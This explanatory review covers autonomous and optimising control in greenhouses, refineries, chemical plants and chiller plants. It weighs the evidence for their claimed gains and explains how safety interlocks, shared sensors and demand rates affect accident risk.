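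To find out how much the lighting mattered, Elings and colleagues swapped the teams' strategies in the simulator. With Sonoma's lighting and everything else unchanged, the team iGrow would have harvested about 40 kg per square metre instead of 36. Using the carbon dioxide strategy of AiCU, the team whose strategy worked best, made a difference of at most 2 percent. The growers would have gained 10 percent from AiCU's planting and pruning, mainly because AiCU grew more stems. Each swap changed only one thing, so the results leave out the interactions that make a greenhouse hard to control.

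The Croperators gave their plants even more light over the season than Sonoma did but harvested less, probably in part because of one such interaction. They kept carbon dioxide low while raising the light, and their pruning left the plants with a poor balance between leaves and fruit.

In November the same team found small spots of fungal disease and lowered the humidity. Heating use rose steeply, but the compartment got no warmer because the vents let the heat out along with the moisture. Heating with the vents open is a standard, if expensive, way to dry the air in a greenhouse, although it would look like a fault to someone monitoring an office building.

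Another team, deep_greens, lost its remote connection in October. Its plants got too little water, and the harvest never recovered. Elings and colleagues left the team's compartment out of their analysis, so their comparison describes how the strategies performed with a working connection.

### Cherry tomatoes, 2019–20

All five teams made more money than the growers in the competition's second edition. The winner, Automatoes, earned €6.86 per square metre, compared with €3.10 for the growers. Most of the gap came from Automatoes' lower heat use, which was 12.9 MJ per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 33.0 MJ for the growers. At the competition's prices and a harvest of about 14 kg per square metre, that difference in heat use is worth roughly €2.30 per square metre.

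The Automatoes team kept the warmest of the six compartments but saved heat by accepting humid air and opening the vents less. A climate computer normally opens the vents in proportion to how far the air is above a chosen temperature. The team bypassed that rule and set the window position directly, using a predictive controller that worked from recorded data instead of a physical model. People chose this method and set the crop strategy partly from expert knowledge, but the software may well have determined when to open a window on a particular afternoon. Hemming and colleagues conclude that no team had fully autonomous control and that all kept humans in the decision loop.

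The growers also lost money on a decision unrelated to climate control. In April they doubled the number of stems to eight per square metre to get two more clusters of fruit from each stem. This increased the harvest but reduced profit, because the competition charged for labour by the stem, and four extra stems for six weeks cost about €1.50 per square metre.

Two other teams' results show how far lamps can replace heating pipes. DIGILOG used 24.0 kWh of electricity and 12.8 MJ of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, while IUA.CAAS used 17.7 kWh and 25.9 MJ. DIGILOG therefore used 6.3 kWh more electricity per kilogram and 3.6 kWh less heat. The extra electricity cost at least €0.25 and the heat saved was worth €0.11, so the additional lighting made financial sense only if it also increased income from the crop. DIGILOG's tomatoes were the sweetest and fetched the highest prices, but the two teams'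 final results differed by only €0.24 per square metre.

Midway through the season, the salt concentration in the water draining from the roots in DIGILOG's compartment rose sharply. Hemming and colleagues think the algorithm probably gave this too little weight for a while. About four weeks later, the tomatoes were notably sweeter. Growers commonly believe that saltier water makes tomatoes sweeter, but other compartments had periods of salty water without sweeter fruit, and salt concentration and sweetness were unrelated over the whole experiment.

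After the season, the researchers used an algorithm to search for better lighting schedules in the simulator. It found one that would have earned Automatoes another €1.40 per square metre, with slightly less light early and more towards the end. The figure is probably too high, because the search picked the best of many simulated schedules and ignored the lamps' effect on temperature and carbon dioxide.

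### Lettuce, 2022

The organisers of the third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge required full autonomy (Wageningen University & Research, 2021). Once the lettuce was in the greenhouse, teams needed permission to change their algorithms and had to pay for access. *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, a report on the trade news site HortiDaily, gives net results ranging from a profit of €5.93 per square metre for the winner, Koala, to a small loss for the fifth-placed team.

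Koala based its heating on the temperature of the crop. Leaves are often warmer than the air in sunshine and colder than the air under a clear night sky, so a controller that measures leaf temperature can turn the heat down when the plants are warm enough, whatever the air temperature. This was a design choice, since someone had to decide to install the sensor and give its reading to the algorithm. Leaving the LED lamps off was also a design choice. Using them carried a fixed cost under the rules, and the crop grew in May and June, when Dutch days are long. Koala managed its screens so well that its plants got more light than those of competitors that used their LEDs.

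Koala's one serious bug also involved the screens. The team had mixed up the blackout screen and the energy screen, so a command meant for one moved the other. On a bright, cold morning, a command to close the energy screen, which saves heat but blocks some light, would have left the plants in the dark. The controller's decisions would still have looked sound in its own records. People noticed the mistake early and paid for access to correct it.

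All five teams harvested too late and spent money on heat and carbon dioxide without earning more. Only the reference algorithm harvested on time, and its profit would have put it in second place. It was based on a trial crop that Wageningen's researchers had grown that spring. The teams had also grown a trial crop, so experience with the crop does not explain the difference.

### Dwarf tomatoes, 2024

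In the fourth Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, teams earned money for the ripe tomatoes they harvested per square metre per day. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) attributes the win by IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University, mainly to its decision to pack in as many pots as it could. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* gives 40 pots per square metre for IDEAS and 25 for both the growers and the runner-up, AgriFusion.

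Growers normally move pots apart as the plants get bigger, so that every leaf gets light and the plant keeps its shape. IDEAS showed that this is unnecessary for a good yield. The plants didn't look attractive, but the competition paid only for tomatoes. Crowding the pots is a discovery for a company that sells tomatoes, but it would exploit a loophole at a nursery that sells the whole plant in its pot, because the objective leaves out the plant's appearance, which the nursery's customers pay for.

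AgriFusion had kept its planting density low for fear of pests. Its captain was surprised by how well sticky traps and similar measures worked, and said the team would have planted more had it known. The fear was reasonable even though it hurt the team's result, because one crop of under three months without an outbreak is little evidence of how often dense planting leads to one. The simulator couldn't have helped because it doesn't model pests.

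It is harder to say whether software or people chose the 40 pots. The rules put plant density under the algorithm's control, but AgriFusion's captain clearly describes a human decision, and Wageningen's staff describe IDEAS' density as the team's choice. An algorithm that searched the simulator for the most profitable density could have reached the same answer, because crowding never causes disease in the simulator.

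Another team, MuGrow, used heat from its LED lamps to cut its gas use. It combined a photosynthesis sensor with model-predictive control and adjusted vents and shading to retain the heat. The team's lead data scientist explains the method in Vertical Farm Daily's *Biofeedback is the future of autonomous greenhouse cultivation* and presents the use of lamp heat as a deliberate strategy. He works for Gardin, which sells the sensor.

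HortiDaily reports that MuGrow did not fully trust its lighting algorithm and restricted it to prevent errors. Because of the restriction, the lamps ran when other readings showed that the plants did not need the light. Those unnecessary hours would also have saved gas, so someone who looked only at the gas meter could have credited the optimiser with using the lighting to save gas, when the saving was partly a side effect of the restriction.

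Several teams had trouble with the greenhouse itself. Tomatonuts, which came fifth, found a large difference between the simulation and real conditions. Trigger realised during the competition that it did not know the technical systems well enough. One team's irrigation stopped and someone had to intervene. MuGrow had never tested its system in that greenhouse before planting.

Harvest timing was again a common weakness. The teams picked their tomatoes a week late on average, and in two cases staff had to intervene because an algorithm had miscalculated the date. Waiting 77 days instead of 70 for the same crop cuts income per day by 9 percent, so the objective already rewarded prompt harvesting. The teams were late because dense leaves hid the fruit from the cameras.

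Some of the strategies were extreme. One compartment had intensive lighting from the first day and another had the opposite, and one team heated very little at the start and a lot towards the end. Yet all the teams harvested within ten days of each other. Stef Maree, a data scientist at Wageningen, takes this as a sign that growers can depart further from their usual methods than they think, for example when electricity is expensive.

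### Luck, skill and one compartment per team

Each team had one compartment, so a good result could be due to the strategy or to chance, such as healthier seedlings or fewer pests. If all six compartments had equally good controllers and chance alone made profits vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the best of the five teams would beat the reference by about 12 percent on average. Sonoma's margin in 2018 was 17 percent. No edition ran the same strategy in several compartments, so nobody can tell from the results whether the 10 percent figure is right.

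The growers' last place in the second edition is not conclusive either, because the reference would finish last one time in six even if all six competitors were equally good. Over the four editions the reference came second, sixth, second and fourth, an average of 3.5, which is exactly what a random order would give. This doesn't prove that the algorithms and the references were equally good, but the rankings alone are no reason to think otherwise.

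Measurements with a physical explanation are better evidence. Automatoes used less than half as much heat per kilogram as the growers and also ventilated less, which reduces heat loss. Repeated success is modest evidence of skill. The same person captained the winning teams in 2018 and 2022, with different crops and rules, but if the five finalists in 2022 had been equally good, that captain's team would still have had a one-in-five chance of winning.

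Wageningen University & Research planned a fifth edition of its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge for 2026. In early December of that year, the competition's page still listed it as upcoming.

### A commercial greenhouse in Ontario

That captain founded the company Koidra, which then tested its controller at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large cucumber grower. *Energy Efficient Autonomous Greenhouse*, a brief from Ontario's electricity system operator (IESO), puts the project's total cost at $1,067,400. Tran, who works for Koidra, reports the results of three trials in *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (2025). Each trial compared a zone run by Koidra's software with one run by the growers.

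In 2022 the software's zone yielded 28.5 percent more aubergines than the growers' zone. The software consistently followed decision rules that Koidra had written down from expert growers, and it did not learn. The second trial, with small cucumbers, used reinforcement learning and yielded 16.1 percent more than the growers' zone. The two gains are not directly comparable because the crop and the greenhouse were different. In both trials the growers controlled the lamps and lit the two zones alike.

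In the third trial, which is the hardest to interpret, the software also controlled the lamps. Its crop was planted in November 2024, about three weeks after the growers' crop, so it got much less sun and yielded 13 percent less. Tran divides each yield by the total light the crop received and finds that the software's crop produced 29.4 percent more cucumber per unit of light, though the summary of Tran's report gives 31.9 percent. An outside verification report, which Tran disputes, divided the yield by the electricity used for lighting. By Tran's own figures, the software's zone needed about 20 percent more lamplight per kilogram of cucumber.

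The outside report's measure is unfair to the later crop because, as Tran objects, it ignores sunlight. But Tran's measure is unfair to the growers' earlier crop, which got a good part of its sunlight in October, when the plants were still small and much of the light fell on the floor between them.

The heating figures have a similar weakness. During the weeks when both zones had plants, the software's zone used 21 percent less heat, opened its vents 11 percent less and had 18 percent more carbon dioxide in its air. Tran attributes the savings to the lower ventilation, the strategy that had worked for Automatoes. The outside report pointed out that the crops were at different stages. Tran answers that the software's zone was, if anything, slightly warmer. That rules out a colder greenhouse as the explanation, but not younger plants. Small plants take up less carbon dioxide and release less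 water vapor, so the vents have less moisture to remove. Crop age could therefore explain part of each of the three differences.

Tran saw no humidity-related disease, and suggests that dry winter air and the heating kept the moisture down. If so, the same strategy could be riskier in a mild, wet autumn.

The project also ran into two errors of a kind that is likely in a tightly coupled system. In the aubergine trial, the software planned the climate around its own lighting schedule while the growers followed a different one. If the software planned for heat from the lamps at six in the morning and the growers left them off, the plants would be too cold. Koidra changed the software to detect which lamps the growers had switched on.

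The other error came from disconnected sensors that reported abnormally low leaf temperatures. Koala's controller heated according to leaf temperature, so such a reading would make it turn up the heat in a greenhouse that was already warm. Koidra added filters that discard implausible values, but they would probably not catch a sensor that reads one degree low.

It is unclear how much of the low-ventilation strategy the controller learned for itself. Koidra first trained it to imitate the expert rules, then let it improve by reinforcement learning within limits based on growers' experience. Tran explains that these limits were necessary because crop data are scarce and a learning controller could otherwise act on spurious correlations. To measure what the controller learned for itself, Koidra would have to run it and the expert rules side by side, in two zones planted on the same day.

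## Learning and predictive control in industrial plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants have used optimising control the longest. Many of them use a type of MPC that engineers devised in the early 1980s, and companies had installed thousands of these controllers by 2006, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006). The best-known RL deployments in industrial plants began only in the early 2020s, and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that built or bought them.

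### Two layers of optimisation

An industrial MPC controller usually solves two problems in turn. The first is a linear program, an optimisation in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions. It finds the most profitable steady state within those limits. The MPC layer then plans how to move the plant there smoothly and, in most cases, sends setpoints to the local loops. Both calculations typically repeat about every minute.

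Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, give the linear program in this form:

$$\min_{\Delta u}\ c^{\top}\Delta u\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta u_{\min}\le\Delta u\le\Delta u_{\max},\qquad \Delta y_{\min}\le G\,\Delta u\le\Delta y_{\max}$$

Here $\Delta u$ lists the changes in the inputs, such as feed rates and steam flows, and $c$ gives the cost of each change, which is negative if the change earns money. The product $G\,\Delta u$ is the predicted change in the outputs, such as temperatures, pressures and purities. Each entry in the matrix $G$ is a gain, the amount by which one output eventually changes when one input rises by one unit. Engineers estimate the gains by moving the inputs of the running plant and recording how the outputs change.

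The best solution lies at a corner of the region the limits allow. At a corner, the number of inputs still free to move equals the number of outputs at a limit. The corner therefore determines the control strategy, meaning which limits the plant runs against and which inputs keep it there. A change in the weather or in a single limit can make a different corner the best, which changes the strategy at the next calculation.

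### How a small gain error moves a distant unit

Two distillation columns at opposite ends of a refinery might share a boiler with 10 tonnes of steam per hour to spare. An extra tonne of feed earns $50 at column A and $51 at column B, and needs one tonne of steam at either column. If the model's estimate for column B is $k$ tonnes of steam per tonne of feed, the linear program maximises $50a+51b$ subject to $a+kb\le 10$, where $a$ and $b$ are the extra feeds in tonnes per hour.

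| Estimated gain $k$ | Profit per hour if A gets all the steam | Profit per hour if B gets all the steam | Column the program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $500 | $510 | B |
| 1.03 | $500 | $495 | A |

A 3 percent error in one gain moves all the extra feed from column B to column A. If engineers revised the estimate from 1.00 to 1.03 after a new plant test, column B's feed target would drop by 10 tonnes an hour although nothing had changed there. The mistake would cost only $10 an hour, but operators at both columns would have to handle a large change in feed. A fall in B's profit from $51 to $49 per tonne would have the same effect, so a sudden move does not prove that the model is wrong.

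Gain errors do more harm when two inputs affect two outputs in nearly the same proportions. O'Connor, Siang and Elnawawi (2022), in *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning*, propose a remedy for this problem, and O’Connor and colleagues use the following gains in their slides for the paper:

$$\Delta y_1=\Delta u_1+2\,\Delta u_2,\qquad \Delta y_2=3\,\Delta u_1+6.1\,\Delta u_2.$$

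To lower $y_2$ by one unit while holding $y_1$ at its limit, the program has to raise $u_1$ by 20 and lower $u_2$ by 10. If the true gain is 6.0 rather than the modeled 6.1, these large moves leave $y_2$ unchanged. If it is 5.9, $y_2$ rises by one unit. Feedback corrects many model errors, but in this case it leads the program to make moves twice as large, and the excess in $y_2$ keeps doubling until an input reaches its limit.

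Engineers can find such pairs with the relative gain,

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the effect of input $j$ on output $i$. It is 61 in this example, and O'Connor and colleagues suggest a maximum of about 12. Their method adjusts each gain by at most about 4 percent, until the two inputs' effects are either exactly proportional or clearly different. If they are exactly proportional, the program stops trying to control the two outputs separately. Larger corrections carry their own risk. The paper cites a case at Mitsubishi in which engineers removed a gain that they thought insignificant, and the controller became unstable.

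A failed sensor can also lead a controller to make large, useless moves. In *Improved Gain Conditioning for Linear Model Predictive Control*, Harb, Sanborn and colleagues studied a model of an industrial catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The model has 8 inputs and 13 outputs, and the inputs have distinct effects when all the outputs are included. The researchers then removed one output at a time, as a controller might do after losing a sensor. In 4 of the 13 cases, one input's effects became nearly indistinguishable from another's. The controller would then have less information about the plant and be more likely to make such moves.

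*Performance Analysis of LP-MPC Cascade Control Systems* (Nikandrov, 2007) followed up an earlier report that the set of inputs at their limits changed more often in such systems than disturbances were likely to explain. In the thesis's simulations, some model errors kept the targets from ever settling, even though nothing disturbed the plant. The linear program could also amplify ordinary sensor noise. These calculations and simulations establish how target jumps can happen, but not how often gain errors cause them in working plants.

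### Two surprises at the Burnaby refinery

At the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, one controller runs a catalytic cracker and the equipment downstream of it. Its model has 64 outputs and 44 inputs, some of which the controller only measures. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues used the controller's records to trace two unexpected actions.

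In January 2020 the controller cut the cracker's feed, which it normally keeps as high as possible. For several hours it had raised the steam flow to an ethane-removal column at the other end of the process, to keep the ethane in the column's bottom product within its limit. The pressure difference across the column then rose sharply, and the controller reduced the feed to relieve it. Plant engineers thought a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane were the most likely physical causes.

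In cutting the feed, the controller acted across subsystems to stay within limits the engineers had set. However, its use of steam had helped bring the column to its pressure limit. An operator willing to accept a little more ethane in the product might have used less steam and kept the feed up.

The other case, in September 2019, involved the riser, the reaction chamber where oil meets hot catalyst. Over about 14 hours, the controller repeatedly lowered the riser's temperature target to keep the pressure difference across a catalyst valve above a minimum. Below that minimum, hydrocarbons could flow backwards into the regenerator and explode. The controller had three inputs that could raise the pressure difference. The first was already at its limit, so the controller used the riser temperature next, based on the costs that engineers had entered during the design.

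Both actions made sense once someone knew which limits were active, and Elnawawi and colleagues did not trace either to a wrong gain. Finding the active limits meant searching through more than 100 variables. In the first case, the researchers narrowed the search to about 30 by discarding those that had not reached or left a limit during the period.

### Clamped limits and idle controllers

Operators who cannot explain a controller's action may switch it off or clamp an input, which means narrowing the input's limits until it can hardly move. Siang and O'Connor give three reasons for this. The solution may be counter-intuitive or its objective poorly understood, the costs may be wrong, or inconsistent gains may make the program trade one limit against another incorrectly. These correspond roughly to an unexplained discovery, a loophole and an error.

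Clamping an input can cause further surprises, because the program then has one fewer way to hold an output at its limit and may move another input instead, such as the feed rate. In a two-input example by Elnawawi and colleagues, a tighter limit on one output reverses the direction in which the program moves an input. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then the staff may have forgotten to restore the old limits, so a precaution at one unit can cause an odd action at another long afterwards.

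In *Switching off*, Boder describes being called to a refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had clamped nearly all the limits, leaving the optimiser with nothing to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience in the process industries, calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

Siang and O'Connor examined 200 days of minute-by-minute records from a controller with 30 inputs and 63 outputs. One input was at its lower limit 96.5 percent of the time, so the controller could rarely use it to hold an output at a limit. Another input controlled an unusual output 0.001 percent of the time, or for about three minutes in total, so few operators would have seen that strategy before.

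The Oil & Gas Journal article gives average controller uptimes of 86 percent in a survey by Shell and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants. It also reports that controllers commonly lose half their original benefit within three years. The figures are old, and the article recommends monitoring software as part of the solution. Low utilisation and degraded performance were still common according to a later commentary, Control Global's *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm*. Uptime also overstates how much controllers contribute, because one with all its inputs clamped still counts as switched on.

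MPC's long record is therefore good evidence that optimisers can run large plants profitably, but also that they need engineers who can explain and maintain them.

### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no comparable record. *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network*, by Willems, Steckelmacher and colleagues, describes industrial applications as rare and lists only a few. In a simulation of three chillers, their RL controller performed about as well as model predictive control (MPC), even though only the MPC controller received a model and a demand forecast.

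The longest-running industrial case is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an RL controller operates two valves on a distillation column. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its liquid level has to stay steady while the plant uses as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the outdoor temperature. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand because the plant's existing automatic controls could not compensate for these changes.

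Yokogawa, a control-equipment maker, developed the controller with a Japanese university. The company reports that the controller learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data (Yokogawa, 2022). Engineers checked its behaviour against past and live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At first, operators entered the commands themselves. The controller then ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with the plant's existing interlocks in place. Yokogawa and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, report that all the product met its specification.

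Unlike most optimising controllers, this one sets the valves directly, so no local loop can correct a poor command before it reaches the column.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa's undated customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that the controller is still in use and that staff are working on a better version.

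The companies say the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control. In a footnote, they define the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column uses. They don't give the amount of steam in the announcement or explain how they allowed for differences in weather and production.

Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. If both refer to the same shutdown, the year of stable operation partly reflects the engineers' revisions.

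During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. An employee says in the customer story that it sometimes makes moves "that humans would never think of" and that staff can learn from watching it. The same employee points out that a person cannot operate both valves at once, which may be one reason people would not think of these moves.

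The story does not describe any of these moves, so an outside engineer cannot tell whether they were discoveries or used up a margin the operators had kept on purpose. The level stayed within about 5 percent of its target and the product was good, which suggests the moves did no immediate harm. The operators' doubts were still reasonable, because they could not have known how the trial would turn out when they phoned.

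### Combustion in coal-fired power stations

In a coal-fired boiler, too little air leaves some of the coal unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) developed an RL system to find better combustion settings. They built a combustion simulator from a power station's operating records and trained the controller offline, without experimenting on a boiler. They report that four large coal-fired stations in China adopted the system and that it improved combustion efficiency in tests on working equipment.

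An optimiser can exploit errors in a simulator learned from records, such as the hotel simulator that linked open cooling valves with hot rooms. The tests on working equipment are therefore much stronger evidence than simulator results, but the developers ran those tests themselves.

Small efficiency gains are also hard to measure. For example, if better settings raise the share of the coal's energy that a boiler turns into steam from 92 to 92.5 percent, the boiler needs about half a percent less fuel. A delivery of coal with 1 percent more energy per tonne would look like a saving twice as large. A convincing test would have to measure the coal's energy content or switch the controller on and off many times while burning the same coal.

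### Chilled water at two companies called Merck

The US drug company Merck makes vaccines and other medicines at a large site in West Point, Pennsylvania. Four chiller plants there, with a total cooling capacity of about 210 MW, feed one chilled-water loop. Phaidra, the company Gao co-founded, describes how it introduced RL there in *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024).

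For a month in spring 2021, Phaidra's software recommended settings for one of the plants. Staff reviewed the recommendations and entered those they accepted. Phaidra reports that the plant used 16.2 percent less energy than under its sequence of operations, the result Gao cited in his interview. By April 2022 each plant had its own RL controller, and by the end of that year the controllers were running the plants 84 percent of the time on average. But their results were weaker than those of the one-plant trial.

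Phaidra and Merck concluded that the four controllers needed coordination. Since early 2023, a fifth controller has used data from the whole campus to divide the cooling load among the plants.

In a simple example of why this could help, each of the campus's four plants has one chiller with a capacity of 4 MW. A running chiller draws 0.2 MW of electricity plus 0.1 MW for every megawatt of cooling. If the campus needs 8 MW of cooling, running all four chillers at half capacity draws 1.6 MW in total, while running two at full capacity and stopping the others draws 1.2 MW. A controller that can adjust only its own plant cannot make that choice, however well it has learned to run the plant.

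The weaker results may have other explanations. In the first trial, staff could reject poor recommendations. That trial also took place in spring, and Luo and colleagues found that their RL controller saved the most energy in cool weather. A single plant on a shared loop might also appear to save energy by shifting some of its cooling load to the other plants, much as a controlled room can draw heat from the room next door. This apparent saving would disappear once Phaidra counted all four plants.

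Phaidra's admission that the four controllers fell short is fairly credible, since the company has little reason to invent a disappointing result. The evidence that the fifth controller solved the problem is weaker, because Phaidra reports continuing improvement but gives no figure for the energy saved after that controller started.

More recently, PharmTech's *Merck KGaA Reduced Cooling Energy by 21% Through AI Use* (2026) reported that Merck KGaA, a separate company based in Darmstadt, Germany, cut the electricity used for cooling at its headquarters by 21 percent within three months. The software, from the German company Etalytics, was running fully autonomously within two weeks of a first test. It uses a model of pressures in the cooling system to coordinate chillers, towers and pumps, and PharmTech does not mention RL. The figure comes from Merck KGaA's own press release, and three months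 are too short to show how the saving varies over a year. It is also not evidence that the fifth controller in Pennsylvania worked, because the company, site and software were all different there.

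## Safety interlocks and fallback control, and how they have failed

The interlocks that stayed in force at the Yokkaichi chemical plant worked independently of anything the RL controller had learned. An interlock compares a measurement with a fixed limit and blocks a command or stops a machine when the measurement crosses that limit. It works the same way whether the command comes from an operator, a hand-written rule or a neural network, so it can protect a plant from some actions that nobody predicted.

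HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance document from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, distinguishes trips from interlocks, though many engineers call both interlocks. A trip acts after a measurement passes a limit, and normally stays tripped until somebody resets it. An interlock in the strict sense blocks a command that could start a hazard, and allows the command once conditions are safe again.

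### A chiller, a greenhouse and a pressure vessel

A chiller cools water in tubes in contact with cold refrigerant. If the water slows down while the compressor keeps running, it can freeze, expand and split the tubes. A flow switch therefore stops the compressor when too little water passes, and a freeze cut-out stops it when the water or refrigerant gets too cold. Suppose a chiller removes 1,000 kW of heat from water that enters at 12 °C and flows at 40 kg per second, cooling it by about 6 °C. At half the flow, removing the same heat would cool the water by 12 °C, to freezing point. The chiller's local loop should reduce the compressor's output before then, but it may not react quickly enough. An optimiser that slows the water to save pump energy brings the chiller closer to its freeze cut-out.

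In a greenhouse, a strong wind can tear off an open roof vent, because the force on the vent grows with the square of the wind speed. The process computer therefore closes the vents when a wind gauge on the roof reads above a set speed, even if the optimiser has commanded them open. On a sunny day this traps heat and moisture inside. If the optimiser had planned to ventilate at noon, it may have no other way to keep the crop cool.

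Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems, and the main international standard for these is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008) reproduces the guidelines to the standard's 2003 edition. The guidelines give the example of a system that closes a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Such a system has a sensor, a logic unit, and a valve or other device that acts on the process. Engineers keep these parts separate from the ordinary controller so that a single fault cannot both cause the high pressure and disable the protection. Under the guidelines, a process that is safe by design is still preferable, and a plant should have sound reasons for relying on instruments instead of a traditional relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open.

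In each of these examples, the interlock stops or closes something, but protecting against other hazards requires keeping a machine running. Stopping a chiller protects the chiller, but if it was cooling a server room, the servers begin to overheat. HSE warns that active protection, which relies on running equipment, depends heavily on power and other supplies, and that one failure can disable several parts of it.

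### More demands, more accidents

Engineers call each occasion on which an interlock has to act a demand. If $D$ is the number of demands per year and $P$ is the fraction on which the interlock fails, the number of accidents per year is

$$f = D\times P.$$

Suppose a dangerous condition arises once every ten years and the interlock fails one time in 100 when it is needed. The plant then has one accident every 1,000 years on average. If an optimiser runs the plant closer to its limit, so that the condition arises once a year, the average becomes one accident every 100 years with the same interlock.

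A designer may assume, at best, that an ordinary controller will place a demand on the safety system about once in ten years. IEC 61511 does not let the designer claim a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or one failure in about 11 years, unless the controller itself meets the standard. HSE gives the same limit.

A controller can increase demands on an interlock tenfold by running slightly closer to the trip point. Suppose the highest temperature in each hour is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the hours are independent. If the average is 2.1 °C below the trip point, the temperature reaches that point about once in ten years. Raising the average by 0.3 °C makes it about once a year. Real equipment has more extreme hours than a normal distribution predicts, so the original rate would probably be higher and the increase less steep. But a controller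 that holds a room near its limit, as the one in the TELUS server room did, still uses up margin that keeps demands rare.

The simple product becomes inaccurate when demands are frequent. An interlock can break without anybody noticing until a test or a demand reveals the fault. Suppose it breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. At any moment there is then a 1 percent chance that it is broken, which is where a figure such as one failure in 100 demands comes from. If demands arrive at random and the first one after a breakdown causes an accident, the accident rate is

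$$f=\lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the breakdown rate, here 0.02 per year, and $\tau$ is the time between tests.

| Demands | Years per accident, simple product | Years per accident, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| One a year | 100 | 136 |
| One a month | 8 | 55 |
| One a week | 2 | 51 |

With weekly demands, almost every breakdown leads to an accident before the next test, so the accident rate approaches the breakdown rate of one in 50 years. Testing more often then helps little. Monthly tests would lengthen the time between accidents from 1,030 years to about 12,000 in the first row, but only from 51 to 65 in the last. For this reason, the guidelines to IEC 61511 treat more than about one demand a year as a separate case, in which the designer has to specify how often the interlock itself may break down.

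Under the guidelines, plants should also check periodically whether demands on an interlock are more frequent than its designers assumed. If they are, the plant may need an interlock with a higher safety integrity level, the standard's grade of reliability. An owner who installs an optimiser therefore has a reason to compare the trip logs from before and after the installation. A short trial will not show whether demands have become more frequent, because at a rate of one a year there is a 78 percent chance of seeing none in three months.

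### Sensors that the controller and the interlock share

The calculation assumes that whatever causes a demand on the interlock does not also disable it. That assumption can fail when the controller and the interlock share a sensor. Suppose a chiller's control loop and its freeze cut-out use the same thermometer, which sticks at 6 °C when the setpoint is 5.5 °C. The loop keeps increasing the cooling because the reading stays above the setpoint. The cut-out receives the same reading, so it does not trip, and the water freezes.

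Suppose one-fifth of the demands at the original plant come from such a sensor. The interlock fails on all of those and on one in 100 of the rest, so the accident rate is

$$0.08\times0.01+0.02\times1=0.0208\ \text{per year},$$

or one accident in 48 years instead of 1,000. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidelines warn that shared sensors are "very likely to introduce common cause failures", meaning single faults that disable several things at once. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer may not be enough. If both connect to the pipe through the same type of fitting, the same deposit can block both.

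In an example from the guidelines, a safety system with three transmitters fails on about 3 in 10,000 demands, so it cuts the risk by a factor of 3,300. Adding an identical system may reduce the risk only a little further, because a single specification mistake, maintenance error or lightning strike can disable both. Two such systems would cut the risk by a factor of 11 million only if they failed independently. The guidelines suggest instead adding a simpler system of a different kind, with a single switch, relays and one valve. The simpler system alone cuts the risk by a factor of about 130, and the two together cut it by a factor of about 430,000 in theory and somewhat less in practice.

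An optimiser's own constraints deserve much less credit than that. A designer can claim only a risk reduction factor below ten for protective functions in an ordinary control system, and the claim depends on how independent those functions are of whatever caused the problem. A constraint check that reads the same thermometer as the optimiser offers no protection when that thermometer is wrong, as with the 47 °F setpoint in the Trane trials.

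### Google's eight mechanisms

Software checks are still useful because they can stop many bad commands before an interlock has to act. Gamble and Gao list the eight mechanisms around Google's controller but say little about what could defeat them, so the last column below is inferred from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Purpose | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Reject actions that the model has low confidence in | A confidence estimate that is right in unfamiliar conditions |
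| Two-layer verification | Check commands in the cloud and again at the site | Limits that cover the hazard |
| Continuous monitoring | Detect violations of the safety limits | Accurate sensors |
| Automatic failover | Move to a neutral state after a violation | A neutral state that is safe at that moment |
| Smooth transfer | Avoid sudden changes during a failover | Enough time for a gradual change |
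| Constant communication | Keep the cloud software and the site in contact | A safe response when the connection drops |
| Backup rules | Run the site without the optimiser | Rules that still suit the equipment |
| Human override | Let operators overrule any command | Operators who notice the problem in time |

The local check is probably the most valuable of these, because site operators control the limits and a fault in the cloud software cannot change them. But a thermometer that reads 2 °C low would cause errors in both layers of verification, the monitoring, and the predictions. An operator could override the controller, but might be looking at the same wrong reading.

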